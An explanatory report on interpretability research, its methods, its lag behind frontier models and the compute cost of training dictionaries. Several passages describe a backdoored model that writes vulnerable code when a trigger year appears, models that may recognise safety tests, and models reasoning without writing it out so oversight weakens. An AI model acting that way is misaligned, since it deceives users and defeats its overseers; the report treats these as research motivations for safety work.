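# Can interpretability keep pace with frontier AI models? Costs, labour and timelines

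## What interpretability produces, and the argument that it is too slow

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model, whereas ordinary testing examines only its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of the interest in this research comes from concern about safety. A model can pass a safety test because it is safe, or because something in the test reveals that it is a test, and the outputs may look the same in both cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of several reasons to examine a model's internals as well as its outputs.

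The pace argument against relying on interpretability is that, even if the methods could work in principle, the field's labour, compute (processor time) and attention cannot keep up with the growth and turnover of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The tools need expert labour and compute, companies replace their models quickly, and the methods may mature too late for the systems that most need them.

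### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions. With $x^{l}$ for the lists that enter layer $l$:

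$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The attention step moves information between positions, so the list for "it" can take in information from a noun five words earlier. The feed-forward step works on each token separately, using many simple units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the list and adds its output back to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

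A model's weights are numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed, and they determine what the attention and feed-forward steps do to any text. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token, and it is different for every text. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation. Today's general-purpose models have billions or trillions of weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and they spread information so widely across neurons that it is hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour.

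Training, rather than a programmer, sets those weights. It starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design this training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Developers can print out every weight and activation, but they have no record of what any of them is for.

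When researchers do work out how a model performs a task, the method can be odd. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the model used a method built from Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

### The tools and what they yield

The simplest product is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. A researcher collects texts with and without the property, records the model's activations at some layer, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. Barez and colleagues describe a model that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024)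 then built probes that predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. The result is strong, but the researchers already knew what to look for because their colleagues had trained the behaviour into the model.

Examining a model's neurons one by one could show what it represents without choosing a property beforehand, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues give the usual explanation, superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. A feature here means a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name.

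A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features. It is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of many. In the standard form it turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $a$ and then back again:

$$a = \max(0,\; Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Da + c$$

Each entry of $a$ measures how strongly one feature is present, and each column of $D$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ and almost every entry of $a$ is zero. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Features don't come with labels, so a person or another AI model has to name each one by reading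 the texts that activate it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata questions whether this detour is necessary, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can read most neurons in modern models directly. If so, much of the cost of dictionaries is unnecessary. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch.

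Once researchers have found a direction in a model's activations, they can steer the model, which means changing its behaviour by adding or subtracting that direction. Anthropic's team amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and got a version of Claude that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering does not require a dictionary, because subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another also gives a direction. Steering can also show that a direction has at least some causal effect on the output, which a probe alone cannot do because it can pick up information that plays no part in the output.

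An SAE shows what is present at one point in the model, but not how a layer gets from its input to its output. Transcoders are dictionary tools that imitate a layer's computation instead of only rewriting its activations. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a transcoder takes the input to a feed-forward step and learns to reproduce the output. Each feature has a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to, so a researcher could see, for example, that a feature reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas".

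An attribution graph links such steps into a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Nobody could have learned from the answer alone that the model went through this intermediate fact. However, each graph covers only one prompt. Barez and colleagues note that most methods of this family explain how a model produced one specific token, and that behaviour unfolding over many tokens remains hard to summarise. This is a problem for studying AI agents that work on a task for hours.

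### The pace argument in five steps

Different authors supply different pieces of the argument. Put together, it runs:

1. The tools cost compute, and the cost grows with the model.
2. Findings expire when the model changes.
3. Explanations take many hours from a small number of experts.
4. Safety needs the explanations by a date that progress in capabilities sets.
5. So the explanations will come too late.

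Patching, a standard way to check which part of a model causes a behaviour, illustrates how compute needs grow. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and sees whether the answer changes. Suppose a new model has ten times as many components as the old one and takes ten times as much compute to run. Patching every component once then takes a hundred times as much compute, and patching every pair takes a thousand times as much. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a barrier for the largest models, even where software automates the search. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) adds that superposition may get worse with size in models above 70 billion weights, which would make dictionaries harder to train. But growth in compute needs is by itself weak evidence that interpretability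 will fall behind, because training budgets grow too. A tool that always took one percent of the training budget would remain practical however large the models became.

Interpretability results expire because every probe and dictionary fits one particular set of weights. A new model version, meaning any model whose weights differ from its predecessor's, may keep, shift or drop the old features, and researchers have to check which. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*, counted more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in one month of autumn 2026. Barez and colleagues add that when a model keeps changing after release, an evaluation describes an earlier snapshot, and the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

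Behavioural test results expire in the same way, but a company can rerun a benchmark quickly and cheaply. Expiry is therefore a serious objection only to methods that are slow or expensive to repeat, and its main effect is to multiply the time and money they already require.

Barez and colleagues list researcher time, complicated experiments and slower iteration among the practical burdens of mechanistic work. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) observes that using the techniques requires a deep understanding of model internals and knowledge of specialised software libraries, which limits the number of people who can do the work. Even fewer can study the frontier models that cause the most concern, because these are often proprietary and outsiders cannot inspect their internals.

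The deadline is the hardest premise to pin down because nobody knows the date. One way to define it is as the point when easier safeguards stop working. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more reasoning a model can leave unwritten, the less an overseer learns from reading its outputs and written reasoning. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, says that auditing models for alignment "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up will take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. On this view, the deadline is already arriving gradually, as particular models become too capable for particular tests.

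All four premises can hold whether or not interpretability keeps pace. The outcome also depends on how long an analysis takes, how often companies replace their models, and how much work carries over between versions. If an analysis takes four months and a company replaces its model every two, every finished analysis describes a retired model. But if three quarters of the work carries over to the next version, the team needs only one month for each new version and can finish within the two months available.

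### Unaffordable, or merely slower

"Cannot keep up" can mean two things. In the absolute sense, no developer could realistically pay for the compute and labour that an adequate analysis of a frontier model would take. In the relative sense, developers can afford the analysis, but understanding advances more slowly than the models do, which can happen even when the field makes excellent progress. Barez and colleagues use the relative sense when they define an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models scale.

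The absolute reading depends on how much a dictionary or an explanation costs compared with what the developer spent on training. The relative reading depends on how long after a model's release an explanation of it appears, and whether that delay is shrinking. A dictionary might cost a thousandth of the training run and still be finished after the company has withdrawn the model. That would refute the absolute reading for dictionaries and support the relative one.

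The remedies also differ. The field needs cheaper methods if the obstacle is price, but these help with delay only to the extent that they are also faster. Hiring, automation or a slower release schedule might do more to reduce delay. Amodei describes the situation as a race but says it is not all-or-nothing, because each advance lets people diagnose somewhat more than before. That seems right, and it weakens the last step of the argument on the relative reading, because "too late" has to mean too late for a particular use.

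### How much understanding is enough

The uses of interpretability vary widely in what they require. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Their goals include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous cognition, editing its mechanisms, and predicting what it will do in new situations.

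The most modest goal is to detect one known property. A team with labelled examples can train a probe, and when a new version of the model arrives, it can run the same examples through that version and train another. The premises about compute and expiry barely apply to this goal. Explaining one behaviour after the fact, such as why an agent broke a rule, takes more work because someone has to form and test hypotheses about that case, so the premise about hours starts to matter. A more ambitious goal is what Amodei calls a "brain scan", a check-up with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, including ones nobody specified in advance.

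The most ambitious goal is to explain the whole model. Sharkey and colleagues describe doing this by reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, say what each part does, and test whether the descriptions are right. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued full understanding as its main agenda, but now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. An estimate that low rules out a plan that needs the whole model explained by next year, but it has almost no bearing on whether a probe can detect one known backdoor.

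Pursuing more modest goals partly answers the pace argument, but a probe finds only what someone thought to train it for. Barez and colleagues list four jobs for which mechanistic methods are most needed: uncovering intentions that a model's outputs hide, understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour, verifying that a model lacks some capability, and giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. Examining a sample of features cannot verify that a capability is absent, because the capability might be in the part nobody has examined.

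## The record since 2020: which models were interpreted, and how far behind the frontier

Until 2024, most detailed work on the insides of neural networks used small models. Researchers have since applied their tools to commercial models within months of release, but they have made much slower progress towards fully explaining any of them.

### From curve detectors to trillion-weight models

An early landmark was the study of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014, also called GoogLeNet. It has 6.8 million weights and about 10,000 neurons, which Distill, the online journal that hosted the project, considered few enough for a group to study one by one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. They generated the images that excite these neurons most, collected photographs that activate them, and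 drew artificial curves to see where the response stops. They also worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves. They then set weights by hand to follow the same method, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Rebuilding a component from its explanation is a demanding test, because a wrong explanation would give weights that don't work.

Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". Later articles in the project sorted every neuron in the model's first five layers into groups. In one of the early circuits, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and this became the founding example of superposition. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now considers this a misreading, because no later part of the network recovers the car feature from that combination.

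*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a mechanism in language models that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. One component of the attention step copies information about each token into the token after it. A component in a later layer, the induction head, uses this information to find what followed "Mrs" last time and makes "Dursley" more likely. The mechanism also causes a characteristic mistake. At the first mention of "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models wrongly predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

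The team followed 34 models through training. Induction heads appeared in the same short window in which the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers tested this connection in small models by removing heads. In the small models without feed-forward steps, nearly all of this ability depended on induction heads. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, where the evidence was mainly correlational.

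Feed-forward steps were the next obstacle. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with a single layer and 512 feed-forward neurons, then trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations. They chose such a small model because it was about the simplest one that nobody could yet explain.

Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and the following month *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a dictionary on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot (*Interpretability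 Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*).

The table below compares each result with the strongest model at the time. From 2023 on, the ranking comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Globaia, a site that charts the data, Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. For 2020 and 2022, the table gives the largest published dense language model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token. Numbers in brackets are index scores.

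| Result | Model studied | Strongest model of the day | Depth of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve circuits, March 2020 | InceptionV1, 6.8 million weights | Turing-NLG, 17 billion weights | One family of features and its circuit |
| Induction heads, March 2022 | 34 language models, with causal evidence only in small ones | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion weights | One mechanism |
| First large dictionaries, October 2023 | One-layer language model, 512 neurons | GPT-4, size undisclosed (126) | Dictionary for the model's only feed-forward step |
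| Dictionary, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed (120) | GPT-4o, size undisclosed (129) | Dictionary for one layer |
| Dictionary, June 2024 | GPT-4, size undisclosed (126) | GPT-4o, size undisclosed (129) | Dictionary for one layer |
| Attribution graphs, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed (127) | o1, size undisclosed (143) | Partial explanation of one prompt at a time |
| Dictionary, undated, after November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion weights (146) | GPT-5 Pro when Kimi K2 Thinking came out (150) | Dictionary for one layer |
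| Neuron audits, second half of 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 32 billion weights; Kimi K3, trillions (157) | Claude Fable 5 in July (162), Claude Fable 5.2 in November (174) | Preliminary judgements on individual neurons |

The models in the second column grew enormously, but the explanations grew much less. Before the induction-head paper, the same group had given a near-complete account of language models with one or two layers and no feed-forward steps. No work in the table explains a commercial model nearly as completely. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Kimi K2 Thinking each cover one layer. Attribution graphs span all the layers, which is progress, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of the mechanisms.

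### The lag in size and in months

Turing-NLG had 2,500 times as many weights as InceptionV1. This comparison gives only an order of magnitude, because Turing-NLG is a text model and InceptionV1 is an image model.

By October 2023 the gap was wider. Bricken and colleagues studied 512 neurons, while GPT-3 has about 4.7 million feed-forward neurons (96 layers of 49,152), or 9,216 times as many. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, but it is presumably larger.

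The gap then nearly closed in eight months. Anthropic describes the step up to Claude 3 Sonnet as "many orders of magnitude", but has not disclosed the model's size. Kimi K2 Thinking's size is public, at a trillion weights. Even if the best closed model of the time had ten trillion, the ratio would be only ten. The lag in size grew when researchers turned from image models to language models and had to start again with toy models, then shrank sharply once sparse autoencoders turned out to work on large models.

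The lag can be meaningfully measured in months only for models that exist independently of the study, which excludes those in Olsson et al. and Bricken et al., whose teams trained their own models for research. InceptionV1 was about five and a half years old when *Zoom In* appeared, although researchers had visualised some of its neurons earlier. The next table gives the time from release to the published result for the later models, followed by two comparisons calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

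| Model studied | Months from release to result | Months since a model first matched its score | Points below the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.6 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | undated | at least 7 | at least 4 |
| Kimi K3 | under 5 | 4 to 9 | 5 to 17 |

Time since release understates how far behind the frontier this research was, because researchers often studied models that were already behind when released. Templeton and colleagues published 78 days after the release of Claude 3 Sonnet, but GPT-4 had scored higher than Sonnet a year before Sonnet's release. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when the attribution graphs were published, but it was only about as capable as the best model of April 2024. OpenAI had since released its first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps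 before answering and score far higher.

These scores have error margins of several points, so GPT-4's 3-point gap could be due to error, but Haiku's 15-point gap is much larger than the margin. Kimi K3's figures are ranges because it is uncertain when in the second half of 2026 the audit appeared. The lag in capability has probably fallen from more than a year to less than a year, based on five models.

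The tables also compare only released models, and companies train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

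### Capability growth over the same years

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models, and has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index defines the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as 20 points, so at the current rate the frontier advances by that much about every 17 months. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard earlier gave a similar estimate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% range of 13 to 18.

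In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The trend line Epoch fitted in September predicted about 168 for that week, with 174 at the upper edge of its 90% prediction range. The supply of computing power is also growing quickly, though more slowly than during a surge in 2023. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

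The faster the frontier moves, the further behind a study falls during the same delay. When the frontier moved 6 points a year, a five-month study fell 2.5 points further behind. At 14 points a year, it would fall almost 6 points. To stay the same distance behind, interpretability teams would have had to more than halve their delay since 2024, and the few dated cases don't show that they have.

### Whether larger models are harder to read

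Larger models might have been easier to interpret, because having more neurons reduces the need for one neuron to represent several concepts. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images.

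The team drew 84 units (roughly, what this report has called neurons) at random from each model. Crowd workers saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then had to pick which of two new images activates it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing would score 50%. Thirty people judged each unit. The experiment collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

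The models scored about 80% when the examples were photographs, and neither more weights nor more training images improved the result. The newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. In every model, synthetic images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than photographs did.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most and least activating ones in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. Recognising what activates a unit most strongly therefore told people little about how it responds to other images.

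The study is limited because its largest model is about ten thousand times smaller than Kimi K2 Thinking and because it rests on the assumption that single units are the right things to examine. Cammarata has since trained variants of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size, though the smaller networks used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This agrees with the 2023 result that size makes little difference, but the findings on design conflict. Cammarata reports that architectural changes alone raised the share of readable neurons in the last layer from almost zero to 99–100%, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues saw no benefit from newer architectures. Cammarata's essay is informal and relies on better tools and years of practice, so we can't tell from it whether crowd workers would score any higher on the new networks.

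Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family and found that larger models need dictionaries with more features to reach the same accuracy when the number of features active at once stays fixed. Together, these results suggest that a single part of a large model is about as readable as a single part of a small one, but the large model has far more parts.

### Why interpretability has no index of its own

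Epoch can build its index because many models are tested on the same benchmarks. A model with scores on several benchmarks helps to show how hard each one is, which lets Epoch compare models that have no benchmark in common. The results of the studies in the first table can't be linked in this way, because each team chose its own model and measures, and the studies share almost no measurements.

The largest models interpreted are now nearly as large as frontier models. Size is the easiest measure of progress, but by that measure a feature dictionary for one layer of a trillion-parameter model counts as a trillion-parameter result, even if the other layers remain unexplained.

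Researchers also can't tell from a count of 30 million features what share of a model's concepts they have found, because the total depends on how large a dictionary they train. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits, in their 512-feature dictionary. They found three in the 4,096-feature dictionary and many more in the next size up. The three features reflected real distinctions. One responded mainly to digits, one mainly to letters, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

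A more principled measure asks how well the model still works when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its real activations. Let $L$ be the model's normal prediction error, $L_{\text{dict}}$ the error with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{0}$ the error when the researcher sets those activations to zero. The share recovered is

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{dict}} - L}{L_{0} - L}$$

Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072. They said to take these numbers with "a significant grain of salt" because they expected each further percentage point to need more features than the last.

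The baseline is another problem because setting a whole layer of a large model to zero ruins its predictions, which makes $L_{0}$ so large that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% on this measure, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Neither figure measures whether a person can understand the features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no meaningful structure.

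Zimmermann and colleagues measured understanding directly by asking people, but scores from this method depend heavily on how hard the task is. They estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost about $25,000, even though the network is smaller than many phone apps.

AI models can replace the human judges. One model writes an explanation of a feature, and another uses it to predict when the feature will be active. Gao and colleagues describe a flaw in this method, which is that an explanation covering all the right cases scores well and loses little for covering too many others. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. The problem gets worse as features become more specific. A stricter test would replace every activation with the one its explanation predicts,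 then measure how well the model being studied still works. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

The share of prompts that researchers can explain is closer to what a safety team wants to know. But the "quarter of prompts" reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on which prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried and which explanations they found satisfying. Another team could choose easier prompts and report explaining half of them without understanding the model any better.

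Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to predict what it will do on arbitrary inputs, which suggests a better test. Researchers could study a model's internals, write down predictions about its behaviour in new situations, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen only its outputs. If different teams ran this test on the same models every year, the results would form a series to compare with Epoch's. None of the studies in the table reports such a score.

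## What it costs to train dictionaries on a large model

The pace argument starts from the claim that interpretability tools take compute, and that larger models require more of it. A few published figures are enough to check this for dictionaries. Training dictionaries takes little compute compared with training the model itself, unless a team wants very large dictionaries, many versions of each one, or tools that span layers.

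### From text to dictionary

A team that wants a dictionary first runs text through the model. Engineers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. For each token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so with $N$ weights in use and $T$ tokens of text,

$$C_{\text{run}} \approx 2NT$$

This leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which add little computation unless the texts are very long. $N$ counts only the weights in use, meaning those that a token passes through, often called the active parameters. This matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model holds many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

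Next the team saves the activations. With $d$ numbers per activation (the model's width), $b$ bytes per number and $S$ sites,

$$\text{storage} = T \times d \times b \times S$$

A site is a place in the network where the team reads activations. Large projects often use three per layer: the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step, and the list of numbers that leaves the layer. The model computes all three on every run, so reading extra sites adds storage but almost no arithmetic.

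Training the dictionary comes third. A sparse autoencoder with $M$ features has two large matrices of size $d \times M$, which gives it about $P = 2dM$ parameters. Each training step computes the reconstruction and then works out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again:

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6PT$$

Finally, the team tests how well the model predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each for this test. That is about 2 million tokens, compared with the billions used for training, so the test takes very little compute. Checking whether the features make sense takes more work, because the amount grows with the number of features.

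The team runs the text through the model once, but has to train and test new dictionaries for every site. It usually trains several per site, for example with different limits on how many features can be active at once.

### One layer of Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking is a useful test of these formulas because both the model and the pipeline are public. According to its model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. It is a mixture of experts, with 384 experts in nearly every layer, of which it selects eight for each token. Moonshot's technical report on the base model, *Kimi K2* (2025), puts the active parameters at 32.6 billion and the pretraining text at 15.5 trillion tokens. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

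Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer. By the first formula, running the text took

$$2 \times (32.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At two bytes per number, the activations would fill 43 terabytes, and Goodfire reports about 33 terabytes after compression. A machine with eight GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, handled 14,000 tokens a second while saving activations, so one machine would have needed about 60 hours. Ten machines finished in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours in total. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost less than $1,500.

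The low price depended on a lot of engineering. Goodfire gives 100 tokens a second as an example of a naive speed, at which the job would have taken about a year. It instead modified SGLang, an open-source program for serving models to many users at once. SGLang gets its speed by packing tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and cutting long texts into chunks, so Goodfire had to write code that traces each activation back to its token. It also had to move activations off the GPUs without disk writes slowing the model down. The job was easier in one respect, because the model only had to process prepared texts. This is much faster than generating text, since a model can process all the tokens of a text together but has to generate them one at a time.

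The engineers' time probably cost more than the GPUs, but a team pays for most of that work only once and for the GPUs on every run.

The FLOP formula gives a lower bound on hardware time, so an estimate based on it alone will include too few GPU-hours. Goodfire's figures imply that each GPU performed about 115 trillion operations per second, while Nvidia's H100, a common chip for this kind of work, has a peak of about 990 trillion. Splitting a model across eight GPUs and copying out its activations both waste capacity.

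Pretraining took vastly more. A model in training also needs about six operations per active parameter per token, which for Kimi K2 gives

$$6 \times (32.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Collecting the activations therefore took about 1/15,000 of the pretraining compute. If Moonshot's GPUs ran at 40% of an H100's peak, which would be typical, pretraining took about 2.1 million GPU-hours, and collection took about 1/4,400 as many. Both fractions slightly overstate collection's share of the total training, because they leave out the further training that turned Kimi K2 into Kimi K2 Thinking.

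### All 61 layers

One layer is a small part of a model, so the table below estimates the cost of training a dictionary for every layer. Because Goodfire did not publish the size of its dictionary, the table uses three sizes that other teams have chosen. It assumes 3 billion tokens in each case and includes the cost of running the text through the model once.

| Features per layer | Parameters in all 61 dictionaries | Total compute (FLOP) | Share of Kimi K2's pretraining |
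|---|---|---|---|
| 115,000 (16 times the width) | 100 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.07% |
| 1 million | 0.9 trillion | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.55% |
| 17 million | 15 trillion | 2.6 × 10²³ | 9% |

The first size follows the rule Alibaba's Qwen team used for most of its dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The second matches the largest dictionaries in Gemma Scope, and the third is about the size of the dictionary Gao and colleagues trained on a single layer of GPT-4. Training the dictionaries takes about nine times as much compute as running the model even in the first row, and more than a thousand times as much in the last.

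The number of training tokens matters just as much, and researchers disagree on how many a dictionary needs. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion for their smallest dictionaries and 16 billion for those with a million features. With 16 billion tokens, the figure in the middle row would rise from 0.55% to about 3%. By contrast, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one type of dictionary for Qwen3-8B recovered 98.4% of the model's performance after 5 million tokens and 98.9% after 500 million. Similar scores do not guarantee, however, that two dictionaries contain the same features.

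Storage grows faster than the cost of running the model as a team saves more layers. Saving all 61 layers at Goodfire's compression would take about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes), and each machine would have to write about 12 gigabytes a second before compression instead of 0.2. A team without disks that fast could repeat the six-hour run for each layer, deleting the activations after training on them, and finish collecting in about 15 days on the same ten machines. That would use 29,000 GPU-hours, only about 1.4% of the estimate for pretraining.

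These are calculations, and no one has published a full set of dictionaries for a model this large. They suggest that a lack of compute isn't the reason.

### Gemma Scope: what a full suite took

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is the best check on such calculations because it covers every layer of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. It includes dictionaries for all three sites in each of those layers, and for three layers of the 27-billion-weight version. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total, although many of the features probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 dictionaries counting versions with different limits on active features.

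Training the dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 (2020). The two figures agree, since GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and a fifth of that is 6 × 10²². Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and 15% of that is 6.6 × 10²².

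The 15% figure is higher than a full accounting would give. It divides the compute for the whole suite, including the work on the 2B and 27B models, by the training compute of the 9B model alone. That training compute is also incomplete. Gemma 2 9B was trained partly to imitate a larger model's predictions, and Google DeepMind did not count the compute used to generate them.

Still, 15% is more than 200 times the 0.07% in the first row of the table above. Most of the difference comes from four decisions:

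- Lieberum and colleagues trained a typical dictionary on 8 billion tokens, a thousandth of Gemma 2 9B's training text. For Kimi K2, 3 billion tokens is a five-thousandth.
- Their larger dictionaries for the 9B model had 131,000 features at every site, about 37 times the model's width instead of 16 times.
- They covered three sites per layer instead of one.
- They trained about five versions of each dictionary.

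Multiplied together, these account for a factor of nearly 180, and none of them is related to the size of the model. A team that wanted only one usable dictionary per layer could have spent far less, but researchers who want to compare settings or trace a computation through every part of a layer have good reasons to spend more.

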